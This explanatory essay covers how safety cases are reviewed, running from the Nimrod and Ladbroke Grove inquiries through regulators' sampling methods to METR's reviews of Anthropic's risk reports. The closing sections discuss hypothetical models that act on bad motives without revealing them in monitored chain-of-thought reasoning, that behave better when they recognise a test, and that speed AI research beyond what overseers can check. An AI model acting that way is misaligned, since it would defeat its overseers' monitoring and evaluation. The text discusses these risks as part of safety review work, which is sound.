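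The Nimrod shows why a search for historical documents can fail even when it finds everything. Engineers who wrote about the cross-feed duct in 1969 couldn't have discussed a refuelling system that their successors fitted twenty years later. The compartment had no fire suppression system, so an archive search wouldn't turn up any papers about one, and it's easy to overlook that such papers are missing. Human Factors 101 describes the work as an effort to locate historical documents that would show the aircraft was safe, when it needed fresh analysis to look for gaps.

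Haddon-Cave shared the concerns of John McDermid and Tim Kelly, who called it counter-productive to reverse-engineer the safety case that people should have written when they developed the system. A case for an old system should identify the system's present hazards, their causes, the existing controls and where those controls are inadequate. It should start with how people operate the system now, since that is where the risks arise. It should argue that the risks are under control rather than that "the system is safe", because this leaves room to say which risks aren't under control yet.

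The GSN standard leaves more room for late arguments, since it includes a method for building one up from existing evidence. Kelly also contributed to the standard, and the two positions need not conflict. A late argument can be useful if it helps people discover what they don't know about the system as it is today. It does harm when its writers have already decided on the conclusion and are looking for documents to support it.

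Building a safety case upwards from the available evidence is risky for an old aircraft. An author could probably use the archives to support a claim that the cross-feed duct met its original specification, but that claim, even if true, would not have protected anyone in 2006. She would find the fire hazard more easily by listing what could destroy the aircraft and asking what prevents each item.

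New systems have a milder version of the same problem. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, wrote that practitioners increasingly recognised that they couldn't leave the safety case until towards the end of a project. According to IRSE slides from a 2019 railway signalling conference, which quote Kelly, most of the evidence still arrives at the end, even when the safety manager asks for it throughout development, and people check whether it is consistent in the last weeks or even days. A reviewer who receives a case at that point can still find a fault, but the system already exists and somebody has promised a delivery date.

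### Auditors at Ladbroke Grove

Haddon-Cave acknowledged that many of his criticisms weren't new. Lord Cullen had heard similar ones during his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, which killed 31 people. According to Haddon-Cave's speech, Cullen's report described safety cases with unnecessary detail, train operators who relied on outside experts to write them, and documents written mainly to satisfy the regulations.

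The evidence on audits is the most relevant to review. Major Holden, a safety consultant and former railway inspector, told Cullen that audits had lacked "penetration" and that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" when they should have checked what was happening in practice. He suggested that the auditors might lack skill, or might believe their job was only to check compliance with a safety case that somebody had already accepted. He said people seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate.

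An auditor can check three different things. Suppose a railway company's safety case says that managers brief drivers every year about signals that are hard to see. The auditor could look for the signed attendance sheets, ask some drivers what they remember from the briefing, or ask whether a yearly briefing is enough to stop a driver from missing a badly placed signal. The attendance sheets are the easiest to check, but they can be complete even if the briefings are useless. If the auditor checks only the sheets, the company gets a clean audit, and people may take that as evidence that the safety case is good.

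The Nimrod case would have done well in that kind of audit. It had reports, a numbered list of hazards, handover meetings, an independent adviser and signatures, so an auditor could have ticked nearly every required item. She might have noticed, though, that nobody had properly filled the post of independent safety adviser.

An assistant chief inspector of railways also told Cullen, from personal experience, that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Several senior executives said they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were. These are witnesses' opinions, and Haddon-Cave chose which ones to quote in a speech about a similar failure. But the inspector and the executives agreed that the workforce should take part, despite their different interests.

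### Kelly's seven traps

Kelly had described some of the same problems before Haddon-Cave reported. His article *Are Safety Cases Working?* lists seven traps, which Haddon-Cave commended to his audience:

1. *The apologetic safety case.* The developers avoid an uncomfortable truth because they don't want to redesign the system. They explain that a part doesn't quite work as intended, but that this is all right because of something else.
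2. *The document-centric view.* People aim to produce a document when they should aim for a compelling argument. Kelly calls this the biggest trap.
3. *The approximation to the truth.* The diagram ignores some rough edges.
4. *The prescriptive safety case.* The case has become routine, with a parade of detail that looks convincing and doesn't add up to an argument.
5. *Shelf-ware.* The case is so hard to get at or to use that people are happy never to open it again.
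6. *The imbalance of skills.* A project needs one person who can build the case and another who can challenge it, and too often it has only the first.
7. *The illusion of pictures.* Complex, colourful diagrams give their makers and readers too much confidence.

Kelly's example of the third trap is a box that claims all identified hazards "have been acceptably mitigated" and refers the reader to the hazard log, when the real position is less straightforward. A reviewer who knows very little about the system can test this claim by opening the log. In the Nimrod case at handover, the reviewer would have found the claim false for at least 40 per cent of the entries.

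The imbalance of skills is harder to correct, because building a safety case and challenging one take different abilities. Authors have to fit many pieces of evidence together, while critics have to imagine how the aircraft could still catch fire even if all the evidence is true. Companies also need authors to finish a project, whereas critics mostly delay it, so it isn't surprising if they hire more authors.

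The Nimrod safety case had too few critics at several levels. The ministry gave the project to someone too inexperienced to manage it, and QinetiQ sent someone to the main meeting who hadn't been properly prepared. Another signature would have made little difference unless the signatory could ask why hazard H73 was still open. It might even have made things worse, because each organisation could take some comfort from the involvement of the other two, and several signatures can give the impression that several separate reviews took place.

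Kelly warns that readers can't judge an argument by the number of boxes or colours in its diagram. He helped develop GSN, but he and Ibrahim Habli also wrote that GSN diagrams can create an "illusion of truth". Haddon-Cave had seen GSN drawings several yards long, and thought that people find false comfort in complexity.

Haddon-Cave's second objection was that an author who starts with the goal "the system is safe" may shape the argument to fit that conclusion. He makes a small mistake in describing this top goal as part of a "fault-tree analysis". In a fault tree, an engineer instead starts with an accident, such as a fire in the compartment, and works down through the combinations of events that could cause it. This is much closer to what Haddon-Cave wants, and a reviewer could sketch a small fault tree to check a GSN diagram. For the Nimrod, she would write "fire" at the top and "fuel"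 and "something hot" underneath, then ask what keeps the two apart.

Neither Kelly nor Haddon-Cave measured how much a diagram affects a reader's confidence. The experiments on risk diagrams described earlier tested comprehension, but a reader can understand a diagram well and still trust it too much.

### Six principles for a "Risk Case"

Despite all this, Haddon-Cave didn't want to abolish safety cases. He called them "invaluable tools in modern risk management" when people use them properly, and told the nuclear engineers that they were here to stay. His Review recommended that the ministry keep them but rename them "Risk Cases", to remind everyone that the purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety. They should follow six principles, whose initials spell SHAPED:

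- *Succinct.* The case should be short.
- *Home-grown.* The armed services or their regulator should write and maintain it themselves, with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers.
- *Accessible.* The people who might benefit from the case should be able to get hold of it.
- *Proportionate.* The effort and cost should match the risk.
- *Easy to understand.* Its language should be plain.
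- *Document-lite.* It should involve as little paperwork as possible.

Most of the principles should make review easier. If a safety case were short, plain and easy to find, a maintenance engineer at Kinloss might read it and tell its writers about any fuel leaks he had seen. That would add a reviewer with the right knowledge for almost no extra effort.

"Home-grown" is more debatable. It avoids relying on consultants who have never seen the aircraft, but the ministry's own team graded H73 as tolerable, so keeping the work in-house doesn't guarantee a sound assessment. Working in-house could also weaken independence. Haddon-Cave wanted each aircraft to have a single Risk Case owned by the regulator, but an organisation that owns a case has a reason to defend it, so somebody else would still have to review it. He did recommend independence as one of four principles for military airworthiness,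 along with leadership, people and simplicity.

Shortening a safety case can also make it harder to check, because reviewers need to trace claims to their evidence and the author may cut that evidence out. Lord Cullen's suggestion in the Ladbroke Grove inquiry is probably the best compromise. He thought it should be enough for a safety case to identify the methods used and where to find the details.

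The new name doesn't seem to have caught on, since the Ministry of Defence still calls them safety cases in its procedures.

### Judging reviews by the ones that failed

Haddon-Cave firmly concludes that if people had prepared the safety case with proper skill, care and attention, they would have identified and dealt with the fire risks, and the accident wouldn't have happened. But he had almost two years to investigate and already knew which pipe to look at, whereas in 2004 H73 was one of many open hazards.

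A reviewer who noticed the hazard would also have had to report it, her managers to take it seriously, the ministry to pay for a change, and engineers to modify XV230 before September 2006. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of success, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of all four would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. These percentages are illustrative, and a clear warning of catastrophic fire might have had a better chance. But when a duct ruptured on another Nimrod in 2004, nobody reconsidered the risk to the fleet, so a line in a report might have had no more effect.

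Inquiries also can't show how often review fails, because nobody opens an inquiry when review works. If a QinetiQ engineer had read about H73 and the ministry had fixed the duct, there would have been no fire and no inquiry. Suppose a ministry has 200 aircraft types, each with a safety case, and two of the types have a crash. Investigators find that nobody had read the safety case for one and that reviewers had carefully examined the safety case for the other. The two inquiry reports would be the same whether 50 or 150 of the 200 safety cases were unread. With 50 unread, the crash rate would be one in 50 for those and one in 150 for the rest, so careful review would look very worthwhile. With 150 unread, the rates would be reversed and careful review would look harmful.

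Critics of safety cases can also rely too heavily on a famous failure. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson says Leveson's criticism includes useful reminders of the limits of safety cases but gives too much space to the Nimrod. He doesn't think the Nimrod shows that safety cases don't work, and he points to published data from the North Sea, where oil and gas companies have long had to write them. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* adds that the military system dated only from 2002, and that industries with longer experience had also struggled to put good practice into effect. The people who wrote and reviewed the Nimrod safety case were therefore applying rules that were still new to them, to an aircraft that was over 30 years old.

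## How regulators and independent assessors organise a review

QinetiQ signed off work on the Nimrod safety case without ever clarifying what its role as independent adviser involved. Independent safety assessors (ISAs) can avoid this by first writing a plan that states what they will examine, how closely, and how they will report the results. *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) explains how to write one. It was published by the ISA Working Group, which has the support of four British professional bodies for engineering, computing and reliability.

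### A plan for the insulin pump

Suppose the company that makes the insulin pump hires Ruth to assess its safety case, which cites 100 items of evidence. She begins by defining the scope in her plan, where she has to state which system and use she is judging and that her conclusions apply to the final version of the case. The working group still wants assessors involved during design where possible, because what they learn there may support or refute claims in the case. Judging how the company manages safety would be a separate job.

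Competence is a bigger problem, because an assessor must understand the technology, the setting in which people use it, and the arguments and evidence typical of such a safety case. She can bring in specialists to fill gaps, and should plan for a specialist's retirement or maternity leave. But whoever writes the plan must know enough to recognise where her own knowledge is weak. The ISA Working Group says that someone who can't do this shouldn't write the plan. Ruth knows nothing about pumps or diabetes, so she should turn the job down or learn a good deal first.

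This rule addresses one part of the knowledge gap, the general knowledge a specialist would have. It doesn't help Ruth learn about the four skin reactions recorded in the company's files. It also relies on people noticing their own ignorance, which they are not always good at.

Ruth's independence is delicate because the company is her client. The company may comment on her reports before she finalises them, but it may not veto them or require changes. Her plan should also let her take a serious concern to someone more senior than her usual contact. The working group suggests that she talk to the client at the start to learn what it sees as the key points of the case. That could save her a lot of work piecing the argument together from old documents, but she would hear the company's reasons for thinking the pump is safe before forming her own view.

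Next she decides how thorough the review should be. She estimates how likely the safety case is to contain errors that matter, and the worst harm the pump could do. She must not base this decision on the level of risk that the safety case claims. If the case wrongly concludes that the risk is tiny, a light review based on that conclusion will probably miss the mistake. An assessor who had relied on the Nimrod team's grades to decide this would have spent little time on the fire hazard they called "Tolerable".

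Judging the likelihood of errors can be hard. The working group lists inexperienced developers as a source of errors because they are unfamiliar with the work, and experienced ones because they may be complacent. It also lists new technology, complexity, reused parts and a developer's history of weak safety cases.

The plan then sets coverage (how many strands of the argument she will examine), depth (how far down each one she will go) and method. She can check a calculation lightly, by judging whether the answer is plausible, or rigorously, by repeating it with a different method. She can review overdoses rigorously and spend less time on a scratched casing. If she planned to examine detailed test results and the case doesn't contain any, she should report that as a weakness in the case and not settle for a shallower review.

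### What regulators choose to read

Regulators have the same shortage of time and many more cases to review. Dallas (2022), in *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment*, tells inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) that assessing a whole submission is seldom possible or necessary. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Assessment of Change Safety Cases* (2019), a manual of about 200 pages for judging changes to a service such as air traffic control, also treats a complete assessment as impractical. Stephen Barker and Andrew Eaton, who wrote the manual, explain in the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2021) newsletter that companies usually submit a report and extracts, with only some of the key evidence.

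| | ISA Working Group | Dallas, for ONR | Civil Aviation Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to sample | Strands of the argument, to a chosen depth | The top claims broadly, then narrow topics in detail | Selected topics, parts of the system and stages of the change |
| How to choose | Likelihood of errors in the case, and the worst possible harm | Significance, novelty and uncertainty, with some less significant areas | Risks from the service, the project, the organisation, the change and the case itself |
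| Early drafts | Assessors may review them to inform the final assessment | Inspectors may see them but don't rate them | Assessors can use the same general method on them |
| Result | A reasoned judgement, which the client can't veto | Green, amber or red | Each concern is a comment or a deficiency |

Dallas recommends the "deep thin slice", in which the inspector picks a narrow topic and examines the evidence for it in detail. For the pump, Ruth might take the claim that an alarm sounds when the tube is blocked, then read the test report, the test equipment's calibration record, and the qualifications of the person who calibrated it. When time is short, inspectors should take fewer slices rather than make each one shallower. Three or four samples are generally enough for a plant inspection. The inspector should choose them, so that the company can't select its best work.

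Reviewing a thin slice helps when the argument is hidden, because Ruth can rebuild one branch properly instead of skimming all of them. It works less well where branches meet. Dallas warns that two specialist inspectors may each assume the other is covering the boundary between their subjects, and the Civil Aviation Authority warns that dividing a case among several assessors makes each less able to spot inconsistencies. Greenwell's readers found a gap of this kind in the whole airspace case, which didn't cover what happens between one area and the next.

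The aviation method separates planning from assessing, although one person can do both. After a first reading, the planner identifies the risks and writes instructions to check, for example, "a random sample of six items" or everything that refers to a certain function. If the assessor finds that the planner misunderstood the risks, they revise the plan. For the least risky changes, the first reading may be the entire review. Barker and Eaton don't define exactly how to match the effort to the risk, because they think nobody understands this well enough yet.

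### Ten documents out of a hundred

Ruth has time to open 10 of her 100 items of evidence. Suppose five of the 100 are defective, for example because the engineers tested an old version of the software. If she chooses at random, the chance that she meets none of the five is:

(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.58

If five items in 100 are defective and an assessor opens ten at random, she will probably find nothing wrong. The first defective item has a 90 in 100 chance of being among those she leaves unopened, the next then has an 89 in 99 chance, and so on for all five. She would need to open 13 items to have a better than even chance of meeting a defect, and 45 to have a 95 per cent chance. She also has to recognise the defects. If she notices only half of those in the items she opens, the chance that a random sample of ten reveals nothing rises to 77 per cent.

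Now suppose she marks 20 items as risky and takes all ten from that group. Her chance of meeting no defect depends on how many of the five are in it:

| Defects among the 20 risky items | Chance of meeting none |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 5 | 2% |

If Ruth's judgement of risk were no better than chance, the overall figure would still be 58 per cent. Risk-based selection finds more defects than random selection only if she can tell where they are likely to be, and she may lack the knowledge to do so. It can even find fewer if the company took most care over the evidence for the most dangerous hazards and made its mistakes in more routine parts of the file.

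Ruth may still reasonably concentrate on the dangerous hazards and accept finding fewer defects overall, because one defect in the evidence about overdoses matters more than three in the evidence about the carrying case. She should be clear about whether she is trying to find the most defects or the worst ones. The Civil Aviation Authority asks planners to balance these aims, among others, when they design a review.

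Dallas's advice to take some samples from less significant areas guards against misjudging the risks. Suppose Ruth takes eight items from the risky group and two from the other 80, instead of all ten from the risky group. If four of the five defects are in the risky group, the chance that her sample contains none rises from 4 to 10 per cent. If she has misjudged the risks and all five are elsewhere, that chance falls from 100 to 88 per cent, so two items give her little protection.

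The sums also treat the defects as unrelated. Dallas tells inspectors to assume that a weakness is very unlikely to be isolated, and to check further samples for that weakness alone. If one laboratory ran all five tests on the old software, Ruth needs to find only one of them and ask what else the laboratory did, but if five people made five different mistakes, she learns little about the others from finding one.

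### Expectations before reading

A sample of the 100 items cannot include a document that the company left out. To address this, Dallas advises inspectors to avoid "passive reading" by working out what the submission ought to cover before reading much of it, then comparing the two. Dallas considers this much more powerful than starting from the company's account, particularly for revealing omissions, which are often the most serious faults. The aviation method includes a smaller version of this, in which the assessor checks whether the list of affected parts contains the ones she expected.

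Having reviewers make their own list of hazards seems to me the best of the measures against the knowledge gap, but its value depends on who writes the list. If Ruth made hers with a diabetes nurse, it would probably include reactions to the pump's materials, and she would notice that the hazard log omitted them. On her own, she might write a list as incomplete as the company's. ONR's inspectors have some help, because they see practice across the whole industry and can draw on ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*.

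Ruth may then ask about skin reactions and be told in a meeting that there haven't been any. Dallas tells inspectors not to accept a spoken assurance on a point central to the case. They may accept one on a lesser point, such as a simple matter of fact, but the record should name the person who gave it. This discourages careless answers, although an honest person who has never seen the complaints will still give the wrong answer.

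When an answer adds something substantial to the case, the aviation assessor must also record a finding that requires the company to put the information in the case itself. Otherwise the reasoning would remain implicit, and the next reviewer would have to uncover it again.

### The assessor's own safety case

An assessor can go beyond a list of topics and build her own assurance case to help her judge the one she has received, as Gao, Karpati and colleagues (2023) propose in *Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System*. Their example is a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. They worked from documents that a Korean developer had submitted to the American nuclear regulator and discussed the argument with an expert assessor.

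A developer's case would normally start with the claim that the system is adequately safe. Gao and colleagues started with something an assessor would worry about, which is whether the system's interactions with its surroundings could degrade the trip. This was too broad, so they narrowed it to a claim about the equipment that sends signals to the protection system. No credible failure of that equipment should lead to a missed trip because of the way engineers designed the protection system. They then developed the argument in steps:

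1. They separated the design of the system from its operation and maintenance, and pursued the design.
2. They divided failures into single random ones, such as a broken valve, systematic ones that can affect several parts at once, and everything else.
3. For random failures, they required the developer to have identified them, characterised them (worked out their causes and effects) and addressed them.
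4. For each of these three claims, they asked for evidence that the method was suitable and evidence that people had applied it properly.

The third step shows why the detail is useful. At Fukushima, engineers had identified tsunamis as a hazard and protected against them with a seawall, but they had underestimated the worst wave, and the waves that came were 13 to 14 metres high. An assessor who checked only that the hazard was listed and had a safeguard would have been satisfied.

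A case built around a concern can also connect branches that a developer's case keeps separate. Suppose a reactor has four sensors so that it stays safe if one fails, but the same technician miscalibrates all four. The design argument relies on having four sensors, the maintenance argument relies on regular calibration, and each could look sound by itself. Gao and colleagues think their approach helps assessors check whether such arguments connect properly.

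The Civil Aviation Authority appears to forbid this, saying that an authority should not add to a safety case, or provide an alternative one, to decide that it has enough confidence in the claims. The danger is that the assessor fills gaps in the developer's case, as Ruth was tempted to do with the press by supplying a two-button control that the developer had never mentioned. But the authority may use its own expertise to challenge or rebut a case. The two positions are compatible if the assessor uses her own case to produce questions and leaves the developer to answer them.

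Used in that way, the method should lead to fewer comments on presentation, because the assessor's claims are about the reactor. She still has to find the developer's argument, and writing her own case takes a great deal of knowledge. Gao and colleagues also warn that people who build a case from the top down often show confirmation bias when judging whether the evidence supports it, and an assessor could do the same with her own case. They present one partial example and didn't test whether assessors who use the method find more faults.

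### Criteria and checklists

Using published criteria takes less work than preparing a second safety case. *Criteria to Systematically Evaluate (Safety) Assurance Cases* (Chowdhury, Wassyng and colleagues, 2019) divides its criteria into those for the structure of a case and those for its content. Structure includes, for example, whether every claim has a subclaim or evidence beneath it, while content includes whether the cage around a press keeps hands out. Very few of the criteria are specific to safety, so reviewers could use most of them on a security case. Both developers and outside evaluators can apply the criteria.

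The division is useful because a case can do well on one half and badly on the other, which a single overall mark would hide. But the published trials on other people's cases are limited. *Assurance Case Templates* (Chowdhury, 2021) reports a preliminary evaluation of one air traffic case and a partial evaluation of another. The partial evaluation used only two criteria, both about structure.

The aviation assessor starts with a checklist, because checklists are good at catching things that should be present and aren't. She checks that the company has authorised and reviewed the case, that the case makes a clear overall claim of safety, and that it covers the period during the change as well as the end result. A busy assessor could easily forget this last check. If the case has not been properly prepared and reviewed, she stops there, which saves her from spending weeks on an unfinished document.

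The same list includes a check that the case appears "free of grammatical and typographical errors". Careless writing may be a sign of careless engineering, but this check has assessors judge presentation at the start of the review, and a company can pass it by hiring a good editor. Barker and Eaton describe most of their later checks as "syntactic" too, meaning that the checks test whether the necessary parts of the case are present, correct and properly related. They therefore insist on competent assessors who can interpret the results.

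A developer who knows the checklist can write the case to satisfy it. If the list asks for a justification that the hazard log is complete, the case will contain a section with that title, and a tired assessor may tick the box just because the section exists. The steps in the GSN standard also get progressively harder, so an assessor who runs out of time halfway will have checked mostly form rather than content. One safeguard would be to require assessors to write a reason beside every tick about content, specific enough that it would make no sense for any other system.

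The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has taken some care not to reward safety cases for their form. In its June 2026 guide on safety cases, which combines and replaces its separate guides on safety cases and periodic safety reviews, ONR tells inspectors not to insist on any particular notation, but to ask whether logical argument and evidence demonstrate safety. It lists several symptoms of a poor case, including that all the expected elements seem to be present but nothing shows how they fit together. ONR also expects companies to be open about where they have used artificial intelligence in a safety case, which should help inspectors judge how much weight to give fluent writing.

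### Drafts, findings and closing them

Reviewing drafts gives the developer time to fix problems, and ONR encourages companies with new projects to engage early. But reviewing drafts also threatens independence, because an assessor who has suggested improvements later judges her own ideas. Dallas tells inspectors to give constructive advice but leave the company responsible for the solution. Their rating applies to the case as the company formally submitted it, before any improvements that inspectors prompted. A company whose own checks missed serious problems therefore can't earn a green rating by fixing them after an inspector points them out.

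At the end of the review, the aviation assessor labels each concern a deficiency if the case would be unacceptable until it was resolved, and a comment otherwise. This helps when a review drifts towards presentation, because remarks about headings are recorded as comments and a missing hazard can't get lost among them. However, the assessor must still have looked for missing hazards.

The guides give less detail about what happens after assessors make their findings. The Civil Aviation Authority leaves resolving them to other procedures, but it requires assessors of a revised case to check whether the company has corrected the earlier deficiencies. The ISA Working Group's diagram of the process includes "close out", but the text doesn't explain it. ONR is more specific. After an amber rating, its inspectors seek improvements and consider withholding permission, and after a red rating they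 withhold it. In both cases, they log the problem and follow it up until they can close it.

All of this describes what assessors should do, with little evidence about whether it works. Dallas calls the thin slice "very good at revealing generic weaknesses" but gives no figures, and Barker and Eaton say their method draws on real-life experience. A regulator could test its own sampling with little effort. After an inspector finishes, a colleague who hasn't seen the findings would examine ten items chosen at random from those the inspector skipped. If, over many reviews, the random items contain serious faults as often as the items the inspectors chose, the inspectors' judgement of risk isn't helping them find faults.

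## Outside reviews of AI developers' safety arguments

Reviewers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have only a handful of published safety cases to learn from, while nuclear and aviation inspectors have decades of them. Buhl, Sett and colleagues argued for using safety cases in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They wrote that as models become more capable, developers need to be able to explain why the models are safe enough. They also thought more was needed before safety cases could do much to inform decisions.

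One obstacle for reviewers is that they have no settled standard for good evidence, unlike an inspector who can compare the openings in a press's safety cage with the size of a hand. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and says it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the safety tests.

Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR has published five reviews of risk reports by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. These reviews show how such a review can go, but they aren't enough to establish what is typical, because all five concern one developer and nearly everything known about them comes from METR or Anthropic.

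### How a risk report resembles an assurance case

Anthropic published its first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe it as practice for obligations that the company might later have under its own safety policy. They concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own was very low but not fully negligible. They supported this with three general claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at very complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals. They also went through nine ways a model could do serious damage, much as Hawkins went through the hazards of an insulin pump.

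The structure has since become more explicit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight numbered claims about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), several with numbered sub-claims, and lists limitations. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is equivalent to the SCSC template's assumption that somebody has identified all the hazards, except that Anthropic argues for it. A reviewer could find the argument fairly easily, but the report has 186 pages, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and would take 31 hours to review at ten minutes a page.

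Developers claim that things are "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely", with no agreed test for any of these terms. METR objected to an earlier report partly because Anthropic never said how often a model could misbehave before the conclusion would no longer hold. Cotra similarly complains that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or refute.

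An inspector at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can withhold permission. METR, an outside reviewer of AI developers' safety arguments, can only disagree in public, and it has often done so when people were already using the model. Anthropic also removes some passages from its arguments before publishing them. The outside reviewer usually sees more than the public does, so the public has to rely on the reviewer for the parts it can't see.

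### What METR could read, and whom it could ask

METR's access varied a good deal from one review to the next:

| Report reviewed | What METR had besides the public text | Time | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2025 | Unredacted report, an internal review, sample data, written answers, interviews | 20 August to 26 October | Checked the review before publication; changed nothing |
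| Sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Five redacted passages, a draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Two weeks to a first draft | Could veto or redact; METR reworded one issue |
| Automated research, February 2026 | A private supplement with an internal review and the questions from a staff survey | 6 March to 27 April | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| Misalignment, August 2026 | The internal version of the report, and nothing else | "Relatively lightweight" | Could veto or redact; did neither |
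| Automated research, August 2026 | The private report and extensive internal data | Part of an eleven-week project | Could redact non-public information |

The veto would have broken the ISA Working Group's rule that a client may comment on an assessor's report but not block it. METR accepted the veto while the process was a pilot and said it wanted to move to allowing only redactions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how, early on, METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions and asked the company to confirm or deny each one in writing. One was that Anthropic had shared everything researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities. Ruth could have asked the pump company a similar question about reports of harm.

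Another concerned the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which people monitor for signs of bad intentions. If training punishes the model for what it writes there, the model may learn to write something more agreeable, making the text worse evidence of its intentions. Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

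Anthropic seems not to have known something about its own model until an outsider asked a second time, and nothing suggests that its first answer was dishonest. A reviewer with only the finished document would have found a confident statement and no reason to doubt it.

METR also wanted to check the company's answers against what its employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR interviewed only one person before it published and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview can't establish much. If one in five of the relevant employees would have recognised a wrong answer, a single interview would have had a 20 per cent chance of exposing it, and ten interviews about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

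### Steps that METR rejected

METR agreed with the main conclusion of the pilot and of both February reports, but was much less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached those conclusions.

METR's three significant objections to the pilot were all about steps in the argument. Anthropic reasoned that a model with bad motives would have to reveal them somewhere in its written reasoning. METR replied that a model might act on such motives without writing anything about them, especially after training of the kind just described. Anthropic also relied on the model's good behaviour in tests, but METR thought the model might recognise a test and behave better because of it. These two objections weakened the argument but didn't show that the model was dangerous. The third was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some of the harmful actions it thought the model couldn't carry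 out.

The argument about Opus 4.6 had a more ordinary weakness. Anthropic wanted to show that the model couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, and most of its standard tests had become too easy to settle the matter. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, and reported that none of them thought the model could do this within three months, even with better supporting software. METR examined the survey in two reviews, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), and found several problems:

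- The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50 per cent.
- Five people had at first given a different answer. Three thought it likely that the model could become a replacement, and two thought that it already could.
- Anthropic went back to those five, and not to the people whose answers were reassuring.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted this as a no.
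- The survey's title and introduction told staff that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold.

The first problem would have been enough to defeat the argument. Anthropic was using the survey result to help show that a catastrophe was very improbable, but all 16 people would have ticked "Unlikely" whether they thought the chance was 1 per cent or 45 per cent.

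More access eased one of these objections. In its first review, METR worried that the follow-up conversations had pressured staff to change their answers. After Anthropic shared summaries of the conversations, METR said it had no reason to think the pressure was strong, though it hadn't seen the conversations themselves. Access could also raise new doubts. Anthropic privately told METR that one of its own published experiments had methodological problems and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability it tested, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the other experiments. Dallas similarly tells nuclear inspectors to assume that a weakness is unlikely to be isolated.

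METR accepted that the risk from automated research was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. It relied instead on its own tests and on the public having used Opus 4.6 for months with no credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of science. This is a little like the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, but METR graded the argument separately from the conclusion and stated which outside evidence it was using.

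That kind of support is also becoming less available. The August report covers unreleased models, for which a company can't cite months of uneventful public use.

### Whether the objections were about presentation

METR labels every objection as being about either "analytical rigor" (the reasoning) or "adequacy of information" (whether the developer has presented the evidence clearly and could easily have added more). Counting the objections in its first three reviews gives these totals:

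| Review | Reasoning | Information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2025 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Sabotage risk of Opus 4.6 | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| Automated research, February 2026 | 8 | 1 | 9 |

Of the 44 objections, 38 (86 per cent) were about reasoning, and none was about layout or house style. The count leaves out three objections that Anthropic resolved privately and includes two that METR dropped from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to fix them.

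A few of the questions concerned wording, but they pass the test suggested earlier because the reviewer can name a conclusion that depends on the answer. For example, the survey asked staff about "modest" improvements to the supporting software, but the report left out the word "modest". Staff who doubted that modest improvements would be enough might have had more confidence in large ones, so the omission made the result look slightly stronger than it was. METR (2026) described the miscounted survey answer as a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence.

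These figures fit the GSN standard's explanation that reviewers comment on substance when they can find the argument. But a complaint about headings doesn't clearly fit either of METR's two labels, and METR's staff could discuss the drafts with Anthropic in a chat channel, so they may have made smaller remarks only there. METR's reviewers also know the field and publish their work, so they are able to write about substance and have a reason to. Three reviews by one organisation aren't enough to show which of these explanations is right.

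An earlier draft of METR's pilot review had 23 objections, and the published one has 12, partly because Anthropic changed the report in the meantime. For the February reports, METR published two reviews of each, one of the text it first received and one that accounted for Anthropic's changes. For the section on automated research, it recommends that people read the original. This is a sensible way to handle revisions because readers can see how good the argument was before an outsider helped improve it, which ONR's ratings are also meant to record.

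### Below two, or roughly two

The dispute over the August report was about a single number. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The concern is that a company whose models help build better models could soon move too fast for anyone to check the results.

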